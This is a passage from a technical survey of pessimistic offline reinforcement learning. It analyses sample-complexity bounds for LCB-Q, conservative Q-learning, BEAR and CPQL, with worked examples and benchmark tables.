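| Bernstein-style penalty and reference values | not needed | 1/(1−γ)³ |

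In the first two rows, LCB-Q's sample requirement has one more factor of the horizon than that of value iteration with the same type of penalty. This is because LCB-Q gives more weight to recent targets, which leaves an effective sample of order n/H. The gap is only partly due to loose analysis, since *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* describes the fourth power of the horizon as tight, in general, for Q-learning without a penalty.

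### Removing horizon factors with a reference value

LCB-Q weights recent targets more heavily because Vₕ₊₁ changes during the run. A function that stays fixed can be averaged with equal weights. Variance reduction uses this by splitting the next state's value into a fixed reference V̄, copied from an earlier estimate, and the difference V − V̄. The target becomes

r + [Vₕ₊₁(s′) − V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)] + μ̄(s,a) − b̄,

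where μ̄(s,a) is a plain average of V̄ₕ₊₁ over a large batch of next states. As the estimates settle, the bracket becomes small and varies little from sample to sample. The main part of the new penalty b̄ is proportional to

√(L/n)·[√Var(V̄) + √H·√Var(V − V̄)].

The factor √H, which comes from the uneven weights, now multiplies only the variation in the small difference. The new penalty is also Bernstein-style, which removes a second horizon factor, as in value iteration.

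The version by Shi and colleagues, LCB-Q-Advantage, divides the data into epochs of 2, 4, 8 and more episodes. It takes the value estimate at the end of one epoch, averages it over the next states in the following epoch, and uses the result as the reference in the epoch after that. It also runs ordinary LCB-Q and keeps the highest of three estimates, the two new ones and the previous one. This is safe because all three are lower bounds.

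The discounted version in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* makes each epoch four times as long as the previous one. It spends a quarter of each epoch averaging the reference and the rest on updates, which restart from zero. It does not reuse samples from earlier epochs, but the final epoch contains about three-quarters of the data.

LCB-Q-Advantage needs about H⁴SC⋆/ε² + H⁵SC⋆/ε transitions. The first term matches the lower bound for tasks with H steps. That bound has one more factor of H than the discounted one because each step has its own transition probabilities. The second term is a burn-in requirement, the minimum amount of data needed before the optimal rate applies. For H = 100, where returns can reach 100, the table gives the required number of transitions divided by SC⋆, without constants or logarithms.

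| Method | Growth | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB-Q | H⁶/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| LCB-Q-Advantage | H⁴/ε² + H⁵/ε | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Lower bound | H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

LCB-Q-Advantage comes close to the lower bound only when ε is at most about 1/H, which here is one ten-thousandth of the highest return. At ε = 10, a more realistic target, its guarantee requires a thousand times as many transitions as the lower bound.

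Burn-in also occurs in model-based methods. In a 2021 analysis by Xie and co-authors, VI-LCB had the same H⁶ rate as LCB-Q, and a version with reference values reached H⁴ only for ε below about 1/H^2.5. The later analysis by Li and co-authors removed this burn-in.

Chen and colleagues write that model-based methods are still the only ones known to reach the optimal rate at every level of accuracy, whether the data come from a simulator, online exploration or a fixed dataset. They leave open whether a model-free method can do so while keeping its memory advantage. The best possible dependence on the mixing time is also unknown.

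## The penalty in conservative Q-learning

VI-LCB and LCB-Q base each penalty on how often a state-action pair occurs in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar et al.) does not need these counts, so it suits neural networks. It adds a term to the regression loss that lowers the Q-values of actions that are likely under the policy and, in CQL's main form, raises those of actions in the data. When the Q-values are stored in a table, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from every update, so the earlier arguments about penalties apply to CQL.

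### The objectives and the update

Start with a fixed policy π whose value we want to estimate. The evaluation update T^π replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with an average over the policy's own actions:

(T^πQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′)·Q(s′,a′) ]

T̂^π is the same update with rewards and transitions estimated from the dataset. In each round, the basic form of CQL chooses the Q-function that minimises

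α·E_D[ Σ over a of μ(a|s)·Q(s,a) ] + ½·E_D[ (Q(s,a) − (T̂^πQ̂ₖ)(s,a))² ],

where E_D is an average over the dataset and α sets the strength of the penalty. Here μ(a|s) is not the data distribution of the earlier bounds but a distribution over actions, chosen by the method, whose values the first term pushes down. The main form of CQL also pushes up the values of the recorded actions. It minimises

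α·E_D[ Σ over a of (μ(a|s) − π̂β(a|s))·Q(s,a) ] + ½·E_D[ (Q(s,a) − (T̂^πQ̂ₖ)(s,a))² ],

where π̂β(a|s) = n(s,a)/n(s) is the empirical behaviour policy, the share of the samples in state s that took action a.

A table can set each Q(s,a) separately. Apart from a common factor for how often s occurs, the part of the main objective that contains Q(s,a) is

α·(μ − π̂β)·Q + ½·π̂β·(Q − T̂^πQ̂ₖ)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives α(μ − π̂β) + π̂β(Q − T̂^πQ̂ₖ) = 0, and therefore

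Q̂ₖ₊₁(s,a) = (T̂^πQ̂ₖ)(s,a) − α·( μ(a|s)/π̂β(a|s) − 1 ).

The basic form gives the same update without the −1. With μ fixed, the penalty does not depend on the Q-values, so the update is a contraction, as it is with any fixed penalty. If an action never occurs in a recorded state, π̂β is zero and the objective has no squared term to keep the action's value from falling without limit. Kumar and colleagues therefore assume in their proofs that every action occurs in every recorded state.

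### Lower bounds for a fixed policy

Let u(s,a) be an upper bound on the sampling error of one dataset update, so that |T̂^πQ − T^πQ| ≤ u(s,a) with high probability. Kumar and colleagues assume that this bound holds for every Q at once, so it still applies when data is reused across rounds. They set u(s,a) to c/((1−γ)·√n(s,a)) for a constant c. For states missing from the data, u is very large.

The basic form converges to a Q̂ that satisfies

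Q̂ = T̂^πQ̂ − α·μ/π̂β ≤ T^πQ̂ + u − α·μ/π̂β.

The true Q-function satisfies Q^π = T^πQ^π. Let P^π average a function over the next state-action pair when π chooses the next action. Subtracting the two relations gives

Q̂ − Q^π ≤ γP^π(Q̂ − Q^π) + u − α·μ/π̂β.

The difference Q̂ − Q^π appears on both sides, so the inequality can be substituted into itself repeatedly. The result is Theorem 3.1 of the paper:

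Q̂ − Q^π ≤ Σ over t ≥ 0 of γ^t·(P^π)^t [ u − α·μ/π̂β ].

The sampling error and the penalty pass through the same discounted sum along the policy's path. A penalty that covers the error of a single update therefore also covers the accumulated error. α needs no extra factor for the horizon beyond the one already in the limit u, which scales with the largest possible value. If α·μ/π̂β is at least u at every state-action pair, every term in the sum is zero or negative and Q̂ never exceeds Q^π. This requires μ to give some probability to every action whose value might be too high.

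In the main form, the penalty is negative wherever μ(a|s) is smaller than π̂β(a|s). CQL then raises the estimate, so it cannot guarantee a lower bound for each action. It can still guarantee one for the policy's average. Set μ = π and average the penalty over the actions of π:

Σ π·(π/π̂β − 1) = Σ π²/π̂β − 1 = Σ (π − π̂β)²/π̂β.

The last expression is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π̂β agree. As Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it is the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. Write χ²(s) for its value in state s, ū(s) for the average of u over the policy's actions, and V̂^π(s) for the average of Q̂. The same substitution as before gives Theorem 3.2:

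V̂^π − V^π ≤ Σ over t ≥ 0 of γ^t·E_π[ ū(s_t) − α·χ²(s_t) ].

The predicted value is a lower bound on the true value if α·χ²(s) ≥ ū(s) in every state. Without sampling error, any positive α is enough, and the underestimate is exactly α times the discounted sum of χ².

The main text of the conservative Q-learning paper states the sampling error in Theorem 3.2 in terms of n(s), the number of samples for each state, but the appendix sets the threshold for α using n(s,a), the number of samples for each state-action pair. The proof needs n(s,a) because a state may have 101 samples while a policy always chooses an action that was sampled there only once.

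The counts also show how well χ² matches the error it has to cover. Since n(s,a) = n(s)·π̂β(a|s), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

ū(s) ≤ c/(1−γ) · √( A·(χ²(s) + 1)/n(s) ),

where A is the number of actions. The bound on the error grows only with the square root of χ², but the penalty grows with χ² itself. CQL therefore tends to penalise policies far from the data too heavily. A policy very close to the data has the opposite problem, because its χ² is nearly zero and its sampling error is not.

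### Why the penalised distribution must match the policy

For a general μ, the average penalty in a state is α·Σ π·(μ/π̂β − 1). This is positive when π and μ both favour actions that are rare in the data. If μ spreads its weight evenly while π prefers a common action, then μ < π̂β for that action and the average penalty can be negative, which raises the policy's estimated value.

The distribution that CQL pushes up is just as constrained. Suppose the method raised the values of actions drawn from some other distribution ν in place of π̂β. The average penalty for μ = π would be α·Σ π·(π − ν)/π̂β. Now take a policy halfway between the two, π = ½ν + ½π̂β. Substituting it gives

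−(α/4) · Σ (ν − π̂β)²/π̂β,

which is negative unless ν equals π̂β. For any other choice of ν, there is thus some policy whose value CQL would raise even with perfect data.

### The one-state example under CQL

In the one-state example, 100 of the 101 samples are of action a and one is of b. χ² is 101/100 − 1 = 0.01 for a policy that always plays a, and 101 − 1 = 100 for one that always plays b. With α = 0.02, the main form of CQL gives the following values.

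| Policy evaluated | Estimated mean reward | Penalty α·χ² | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 0.600 | 0.0002 | 5.998 | 6 |
| always b | 1.000 | 2 | −10 | 5 |
| behaviour policy | 0.604 | 0 | 6.040 | 5.990 |

The prediction for a is almost exact, but the prediction for b is 15 too low. This makes it negative, although no policy in this problem can have a negative return. The sampling error on b is only 0.5 per step. With an α of 0.005, the penalty would have been 0.5 and the prediction exactly 5.

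As with other proximal penalties, more data would not reduce the penalty on b as long as α stays fixed. With 10,000 samples of a, 100 of b and averages equal to the true means, the penalty on b would still be about 2. The prediction for b would fall to −15, because there would no longer be a lucky reward to partly offset the penalty. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, so α has to shrink too.

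The lucky reward makes the prediction for the behaviour policy about 0.05 too high, and no value of α can correct this because that policy has no penalty. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, whose threshold for α divides by χ² and becomes infinite when π equals π̂β.

The basic form predicts 5.798 for a and −10.2 for b. Both predictions are lower because the basic form's penalty is larger by α at every step, and these differences add up to 0.2.

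With a uniform μ and greedy updates, the penalty on a is 0.02 × (0.5 × 1.01 − 1) = −0.0099, which is a small bonus, and the penalty on b is 0.02 × (0.5 × 101 − 1) = 0.99. The greedy policy correctly chooses a, but the estimated value of a settles at (0.6 + 0.0099) × 10 = 6.099, above the true value of 6. There is no sampling error on a, so the whole overestimate comes from the mismatch between μ and the policy.

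### From evaluation to a learned policy

The lower bound holds for each policy separately, but switching greedily between evaluations can go wrong. After CQL evaluates "always a" with α = 0.02, its estimate for b is 1 + 0.02 + 0.9 × 5.998 = 6.418. This is above both the true 5.9 and the estimate of 5.998 for a, so a greedy step switches to b. Evaluating "always b" gives −10 for b and 0.62 − 9 = −8.38 for a, so the next greedy step switches back to a, and the two policies alternate forever.

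One way to avoid this is to search directly for the policy with the highest predicted value. Kumar and colleagues prove that this policy maximises

return in the estimated environment − α/(1−γ) · (average χ² in the states it visits).

In the one-state example, the solution is a stochastic policy. If it plays b with probability p, its χ² is 102.01·(p − 1/101)² and its true value is 6 − p.

| α | Probability of b | Predicted value | True value |
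|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 6.82 | 5.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 6.24 | 5.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 6.08 | 5.97 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 6.04 | 5.99 |

A larger α moves the policy towards the behaviour policy, which plays b with probability 0.0099, and never towards the optimal policy. The prediction is too high in every row. Near the behaviour policy, the gain from b's lucky reward grows in proportion to p, while the penalty grows with the square of the distance from it. The selected policy is therefore always one for which α is too small to offset the error. At α = 0.005, the penalty exactly offsets the error for "always b", but the selected policy plays b 40% of the time, and the penalty offsets less than half of the error for that policy.

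Kumar and colleagues also bound how far the selected policy can fall below the behaviour policy. The bound is a sampling term that contains √(A·(χ² + 1)/n(s)), minus the policy's improvement in the estimated environment. It therefore limits the harm when data are scarce, but guarantees improvement only once the sampling term is small. In the example, the actual shortfall at α = 0.02 is 0.1.

Solving for the best policy in this way is expensive, because every candidate needs its own evaluation. The practical algorithm lets μ adapt to the current Q-function. In each state it chooses the μ that maximises Σ μ·Q plus the entropy of μ. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and the penalty term in the objective becomes

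α·E_D[ log Σ over a of exp(Q(s,a)) − Σ over a of π̂β(a|s)·Q(s,a) ].

In the tabular case, the update has the same form as before, but μ now depends on the new Q-values, so the equation has to be solved for all actions in a state together. The update is still a contraction. If the targets in a state rise by at most x, the action whose Q-value rises most cannot become less probable under μ. Its penalty therefore cannot fall, and its Q-value rises by at most x. The same argument, applied to the action whose Q-value falls most, limits how far any value can fall.

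With greedy updates and α = 0.02, this version chooses action a in the one-state example. Action b has a probability of about 0.40 under μ, and the estimates are 6.08 for a and 5.68 for b. The policy is optimal, but its predicted value is again slightly above its true value because μ and the greedy policy differ.

For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues train a separate policy network alongside the Q-function. They prove a lower bound for this case that holds, ignoring sampling error, if the policy stays close to the one proportional to exp(Q). They therefore give the policy network a learning rate of 0.00003, compared with 0.0001 or 0.0003 for the Q-function.

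### Predicted and true values in neural networks

Kumar and colleagues checked the lower bound on three datasets for hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from D4RL, a public collection of offline benchmarks. For each method, they averaged the predicted value over states in the data and subtracted the discounted return the learned policy actually collected. The methods included an ensemble that takes the lowest prediction of 20 Q-functions, and BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy.

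| Dataset | CQL, log-sum-exp form | CQL, basic form | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 2,470 | 1,399.5 |
| medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 885,000 | 4.3 |

Only the two forms of CQL predicted values below the true ones. The basic form underestimated them by 2 to 21 times as much as the form that also raises the values of recorded actions, which agrees with the theory that raising those values tightens the bound. The ensemble's errors were so large that its values had evidently diverged.

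These are averages over states, so they do not rule out overestimates in individual states. They also do not test the threshold for α, which the algorithm adjusted automatically during training. A low prediction does not guarantee a better policy either. On the medium-expert data, CQL scored 111.0, slightly below the 111.9 scored by simple imitation of the data, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. On the mixed data, however, CQL scored 48.6 and imitation scored 11.8.

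Another experiment tested whether CQL ranks unfamiliar actions below familiar ones. The theory predicts that it does, because the average penalty over the behaviour policy's own actions is Σ π̂β·(μ/π̂β − 1) = 0, while the average over μ is α·χ². Each update therefore widens the gap between the two groups. The experiment used two hopper datasets and compared the highest Q-value among several random actions with the Q-value of the recorded action. The recorded action generally had the higher value under CQL, whereas the random action did under BEAR, by a margin that grew during training. BEAR's performance on the expert data eventually deteriorated.

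### A guarantee with function approximation

Kumar and colleagues extended their lower bound to linear Q-functions and, under strong simplifying assumptions, to very wide neural networks. In both cases, α must also be large enough to offset any overestimate that arises because the function class cannot represent the targets. But a lower bound on a policy's value does not limit its suboptimality, since a policy with a low predicted value can also be poor. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) give the first suboptimality bound for CQL with a general function class in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*.

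They consider tasks with H steps, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. Each step also has a cost of τ·KL(π‖π_ref), which discourages the policy from departing from a given reference policy π_ref. The value of a state under a candidate function f is then a softened maximum,

f(s) = τ·log Σ over a of π_ref(a|s)·exp(f(s,a)/τ).

CQL chooses from a class F the function f̂ that minimises

E_D[ f(s) − f(s,a) ] + κ·E_D[ (f(s,a) − (T̂f)(s,a))² ].

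Here T̂f is the best fit to the targets r + f(s′) within a second class G. Liu and colleagues write α for the cost τ and λ for the Bellman-error weight κ. Dividing the objective by 2κ shows that 1/(2κ) plays the role of α in the earlier objectives, so a large κ means weak pessimism.

The first term makes the method pessimistic about the value of the starting state s₁. If f satisfies the Bellman equation, f(s,a) equals the reward plus the expected f(s′). The first term is then the average of f(s) − f(s′) over the data, minus the average reward, which is the same for every f. If states appear in the data with the same frequencies as in complete episodes, the values at successive steps cancel in the first average, leaving f(s₁)/H. CQL therefore looks for a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation and has a low starting value.

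The guarantee assumes that

- F contains Q⋆ for the task with the KL cost;
- G contains the exact update of every function in F, which is Bellman completeness with two classes;
- the n transitions are independent, and the states at each step occur as often as the previous step's transitions would produce them;
- the method finds the exact minimum of the objective.

With probability 1−δ, the suboptimality is then at most a constant times

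(H⁴/τ²) · ( κ·H²·L/n + H·C⋆/κ ), where L = log(|F|·|G|/δ).

The returns include the KL cost, the optimal policy maximizes these returns, and C⋆ is that policy's single-policy coverage coefficient. The term with L comes from sampling error. It increases with κ because a larger κ gives more weight to a noisy estimate of the Bellman error. The term with C⋆ arises because a small κ allows Bellman errors in exchange for a lower starting value, and poor coverage can make these errors larger on the optimal path.

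The two terms are equal when κ = √(C⋆·n/(H·L)), which gives a bound of order

(H^(11/2)/τ²) · √(C⋆·L/n).

The suboptimality therefore falls as n^(−1/2), and so does the corresponding α, which matches the rate of the sampling error in a table. If C⋆ is unknown, setting κ = √(n/(H·L)) gives the same rate in n, with 1 + C⋆ in place of √C⋆. The powers of H are approximate, because parts of the proof treat sums over an episode as if they were averages.

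Halving τ requires 16 times as much data for the same bound. A user who cares only about ordinary reward has to make τ small, because the KL term biases the choice of policy. With a uniform reference policy, this bias is at most τ·H·log A. Keeping it below a tolerated loss ε requires shrinking τ in proportion to ε, so the required data grow as 1/ε⁶, even if C⋆ and the function classes stay the same.

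### Why knowing Q⋆ may not be enough

Liu and colleagues prove that without an extra condition such as the KL cost, no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning, even under the other assumptions, which already seem strong. Their counterexample has a class of only four functions that contains Q⋆ and is Bellman complete, and the data cover the optimal policy with C⋆ = 2.

An episode begins in state s₁ with a choice between actions u and v. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, the other gives it with probability ½ + Δ, and the reward is otherwise 0. The worse action leads to a random state in group A, and the better one leads to a random state in group B. Each group has m states, where there is no choice of action and no reward. All states in group A lead to the final state s_A, and all states in group B lead to the final state s_B.

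The final states have three actions, x, y and z. The learner does not know which of x and y is the harmful one.

| Final state | Reward for z | Reward for the better of x and y | Reward for the worse of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| s_B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The behaviour policy chooses u and v equally often and always chooses z at the end. The optimal policy chooses the better first action and then z, for a total of 3/2 + Δ.

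Both final states have an optimal value of 1, so Q⋆ assigns 1 to every middle state and does not distinguish between the groups. At the start, the two actions have optimal values of 3/2 + Δ and 3/2, a difference of only Δ. But achieving 3/2 requires choosing correctly between x and y in s_A, and the data contain no information about which is correct. A random choice between them gives −½ on average, so the learner should take z and receive 0. The wrong first action therefore gives a return of ½, which is 1 + Δ below the optimum.

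The data offer two ways to identify the better first action. The learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can find a middle state that occurs both after u or v in one record and before s_A or s_B in another. If the records are separate transitions, such a match is unlikely until the sample size reaches about √m. With n transitions from each stage, the expected loss of any algorithm is at least

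½ · ( 1 − 6n²/m − 4Δ·√n ).

For n = 1,000, m = 100 million and Δ = 0.001, this is about 0.41.

To obtain a bound for smaller losses, Liu and colleagues place this problem inside a larger one that reaches it with probability 4ε. An expected loss of at most ε then requires a number of samples of order

(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² },

where S is the number of states. Since S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, no polynomial in C⋆, H, 1/ε and log|F| is always enough. This does not conflict with the tabular guarantees, whose sample size grows with S. Function approximation is supposed to remove that dependence.

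Complete episodes would make the original problem easy, because each would show whether u led to s_A or s_B. Liu and colleagues therefore add more middle steps and an action that moves the agent to a random state in either group. The behaviour policy takes this action half the time, so the end of almost every long episode no longer depends on its beginning. The lower bound then becomes the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by ε and a polynomial in H.

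Pessimism about the starting value does not help here, because all four functions in the class give s₁ the same value, 3/2 + Δ. The result applies to general function classes. Liu and colleagues report that Golowich and Moitra proved in 2024 that realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are sufficient for linear classes.

### How a value gap or regularisation helps

A large value gap makes the counterexample easy, because the rewards of u and v then differ visibly. The general argument uses the Bellman error along the optimal path. Suppose there is no KL cost, and a method selects a function f̂ with f̂(s₁) ≤ V⋆(s₁). It can do so by taking the lowest starting value among all functions that are consistent with the data, since Q⋆ is one of them. Let B be the absolute value of the expected sum of f̂ − Tf̂ along the path of π⋆. The values at successive steps cancel as before,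 which gives

Σ over steps of E_π⋆[ f̂(s) − f̂(s,π⋆(s)) ] ≤ B.

Every term on the left is nonnegative. If the best action under f̂ has a value at least Δ higher than every other action in every state, each disagreement between π⋆ and the greedy policy of f̂ adds at least Δ to the left side. The probability of any disagreement on the optimal path is then at most B/Δ, and the loss is at most H·B/Δ. Completeness and coverage make B shrink as √(C⋆/n), so the number of samples needed for a loss of ε grows as C⋆/(Δ²ε²).

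This argument uses the gap in f̂, which may be much smaller than the gap in Q⋆. Liu and colleagues propose another algorithm whose guarantee depends on the gap in Q⋆. It chooses a distribution over policies by weighing the worst possible loss in each environment consistent with the data against how badly the remaining candidate functions fit that environment's optimal path.

KL regularisation replaces the gap by making the policy change smoothly with f. In each state, π⋆ falls short of the softened maximum by exactly τ·KL(π⋆‖π̂), where π̂ is the policy of f̂. The same cancellation therefore limits the total KL divergence along the optimal path to B/τ. A standard inequality would then give a loss proportional to √B, and so a sample size of order 1/ε⁴, the rate in earlier work by Uehara and co-authors. Liu and colleagues improve this to 1/ε² by using the fact that π⋆ maximises the regularised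 return. Small changes to a maximiser have no first-order effect on the return, so the loss is proportional to the KL divergence rather than its square root.

Regularisation does not solve the counterexample as it stands, because it changes what the assumptions require. If the reference policy gives every action positive probability, the regularised optimal policy sometimes takes x or y in s_A. The data never contain these actions, so C⋆ is infinite. If the reference policy is the behaviour policy, x and y carry an infinite regularisation penalty and s_A is worth 0. The middle states in group A are then worth 0 and those in group B are worth 1, so the four functions no longer include Q⋆. The logarithm of the size of a class that covers every possible division into groups is about 1.39m, and the bound for CQL grows with this logarithm.

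### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Xie and co-authors introduced in 2021, applies pessimism to each policy separately. It scores each policy π by the lowest value given by any function that approximately satisfies the evaluation equation f = T^πf on the data, then returns the policy with the highest score. Liu and colleagues contrast this with methods that first choose the most pessimistic candidate for Q⋆ and then act greedily on it.

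Their example has one state, two actions and two candidate functions that are both consistent with the data.

| | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

An agent that is pessimistic about Q⋆ selects candidate 2, which has the lower optimal value, and plays y. It loses 1 if candidate 1 is true. An agent that is pessimistic about policies compares the worst-case value of each action, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so it plays x and loses at most 0.02.

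A low estimate of V⋆(s₁) therefore provides less protection than a low estimate of the returned policy's own value. VI-LCB with a valid penalty gives a low estimate of the policy's value, as does the evaluation form of CQL when α is large enough for that policy. The form of CQL that Liu and colleagues analyse gives a low estimate only of the optimal value, and it relies on the KL cost to turn that into a bound on the policy's loss.

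Bellman-consistent pessimism requires no value gap or KL penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are enough if the function class contains Q^π for the candidate policies and not just Q⋆. In the counterexample, the Q-function of a policy that ends with z separates group A from group B, so the class would again need a function for every possible division of the middle states.

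## Variants that reduce excess pessimism

The loss of a pessimistic method is at most twice the penalty along the optimal path, plus any overestimation along the learned policy's path that the penalty doesn't cover. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) tends to make the penalty too large for policies far from the data. Its variants shrink the penalty, keep doubtful actions out of the targets, or shorten the series over which errors add up, but each introduces some bias or risk.

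### Support constraints

An update can exclude unfamiliar actions altogether, so that they need no penalty. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed such an update and built the method BEAR on it. For a set Π of allowed policies, the update is

(T^ΠQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over π in Π of Σ π(a′|s′)·Q(s′,a′) ].

This is ordinary value iteration in an environment where the agent picks an allowed policy at each step, so it contracts with factor γ. V^Π is the value function at its fixed point. The loss is the sum of V⋆ − V^Π, which comes from excluding good policies, and V^Π − V^π̂, which comes from errors in the updates.

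For the cost of exclusion, let g(Π) be the largest gap in any state between the best Q⋆ and the best average of Q⋆ that an allowed policy can reach. The usual fixed-point argument gives V⋆ − V^Π ≤ g(Π) + γ·max(V⋆ − V^Π), so this cost is at most g(Π)/(1−γ). The rest follows from Munos's bound with the policies restricted to Π:

average loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · C(Π) · E_μ[largest error at an allowed action] + g(Π)/(1−γ).

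The published theorem omits the factor of 2 that appears in its proof. E_μ averages over the states in the data, and C(Π) compares those states with the ones that any sequence of allowed policies can reach.

BEAR's analysis allows only actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability at least p. Across states in the data, the largest error at an allowed action then averages at most ‖e‖_μ/√p, where ‖e‖_μ is the root-mean-square error that regression controls. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this limit ten times as large. It can also raise C(Π), because the additional actions can lead to rarely visited states. If every reachable state makes up at least a share f of the data, C(Π) is at most 1/f. But a lower p also excludes fewer good actions, which reduces g(Π).

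In the one-state example, action b makes up 0.0099 of the data. With p = 0.01, the update excludes b, and the method plays a and loses no value. With p = 0.005, the update includes b, and the method loses 1. But the single observed reward of 1 is also consistent with b having a true mean of 1. In that case the optimal value would be 10, and excluding b would lose 4. The data are the same in both cases, so no rule for choosing p from the data can avoid a loss in both.

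For continuous actions, BEAR replaces the hard cut-off with a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of sampled actions. With four or five samples, this distance depends mostly on whether the two sets cover the same range. Each dataset in the experiments contained a million transitions from a random, partly trained or nearly optimal policy. Ordinary Q-learning often did well on random data but failed on nearly optimal data, and batch-constrained Q-learning, which stays closer to the recorded actions, did the reverse. BEAR learned from both and clearly beat the other two methods on data from the partly trained policy. Its performance sometimes fell during long training runs.

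### Multi-step targets

A recorded trajectory contains several rewards in a row, but a one-step target uses only the first and takes the rest from an estimate. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined longer targets with the CQL penalty in a method called CPQL. Its n-step target adds up n recorded rewards and then uses the current estimate for the learned policy π:

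r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·r_(n−1) + γⁿ·Σ π(a|sₙ)·Q̂(sₙ,a).

CPQL averages these targets with weights (1−λ)·λ^(n−1), where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step target remains. The current estimate enters the n-step target with a discount of γⁿ, so the whole update contracts with factor

(1−λ)·(γ + λγ² + λ²γ³ + …) = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ).

At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for λ = 0 and 0.908 for λ = 0.9. Reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds in the first case and 48 in the second.

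The shorter geometric series also limits how much regression errors accumulate. An error of ε in every round adds up to at most ε(1−γλ)/(1−γ), which is 100ε for λ = 0 and 10.9ε for λ = 0.9. The experiments cut the targets off after five steps, which raises the latter to about 25ε. This helps only if the longer, noisier targets do not make each regression less accurate.

Multi-step updates do not reduce the bound on accumulated sampling error in the same way. Kim and Oh bound the sampling error of one multi-step update by 1/(1−γλ) times that of a one-step update. Multiplying this factor by the sum of the series, (1−γλ)/(1−γ), gives the usual 1/(1−γ).

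### The fixed point of CPQL

Faster convergence comes with a different limit. The recorded rewards in a target come from the behaviour policy's actions, so the update partly evaluates that policy. For a fixed π, its fixed point is the Q-function of the mixture

m = λ·π̂β + (1−λ)·π,

which picks an action from the empirical behaviour policy π̂β with probability λ and from π otherwise.

Adding the CQL penalty α·(π/π̂β − 1) leaves this interpretation intact. The penalty averages to zero over the behaviour policy's own actions, so the recorded part of the trajectory does not multiply it. Its average over the mixture's actions is α(1−λ)·χ², where χ² again measures the distance between π and π̂β. Without sampling error, the estimate therefore satisfies

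V̂^m = V^m − α(1−λ)·Σ γ^t·E_m[χ²(s_t)].

In the one-state example with α = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, if the policy always plays b, the mixture plays b about half the time and has a true value of 5.50. CPQL predicts (0.802 − 1) × 10 = −1.98, about 7.5 too low. CQL's prediction for the same policy was 15 too low.

A smaller underestimate does not necessarily make the guarantee easier to satisfy. With sampling error, the proof requires α to grow with λ in proportion to 1/((1−λ)(1−γλ)). At γ = 0.99, this makes the required α about 11 times larger at λ = 0.7 than at λ = 0. However, small values of α worked well in the experiments.

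Kim and Oh also prove that, without sampling error, the mixture built from the best π is at least as good as the behaviour policy. With sampling error, the guarantee weakens by a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples per state. At λ = 0, this is the known result for CQL, so the safety guarantee itself is not new.

Their bound on suboptimality shows the tradeoff more directly. Apart from sampling terms, the mixture loses at most

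2λ/(1−γ)² · E[TV(π⋆,π̂β)] + 2α(1−λ)/(1−γ) · E[ TV(π⋆,π̂)·(ξ + γχ²/(1−γ)) ].

Here TV is the total variation distance used in the proximal penalty, π̂ is the selected policy, and ξ is the sum over actions of (π⋆ + π̂)/π̂β. Raising λ increases the first term, which is small only if the behaviour policy is nearly optimal. Raising λ also scales down the second term, which is large when π⋆ or π̂ favours actions that are rare in the data. The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing λ, because at γ = 0.99 its first term alone exceeds the highest possible return unless λ·TV(π⋆,π̂β) is below 0.005.

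The one-state example separates the two effects. With α = 0.02, the best π plays b 10.8% of the time whatever the value of λ, just as under CQL. At λ = 0.5, the mixture plays b 5.9% of the time, and its loss falls from 0.11 to 0.06. All of this gain comes from blending in a behaviour policy that happens to be good.

### What the CPQL experiments show

The practical algorithm trains a policy network to maximise the Q-function and does not mix recorded actions back in, so the theorems do not cover the resulting policy. Whether the longer targets help is therefore an empirical question.

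The clearest test held α at 5 and changed only λ. It used 200,000 transitions from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, collected by a policy that scored 20 on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert level.

| Method | Score | Average estimated Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 45.9 | 75.9 |
| CPQL, λ = 0.3 | 63.5 | 129.6 |
| CPQL, λ = 0.7 | 81.3 | 174.3 |
| λ = 0.7 without a penalty | 0.1 | 438.7 |

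The behaviour policy's average Q-value was about 193, so CQL was far too pessimistic. Larger values of λ removed most of the gap. Without the penalty, the values were much too high and the policy failed. Setting λ = 0.7 helped even though the behaviour policy was poor, a case where the bound suggests a large bias.

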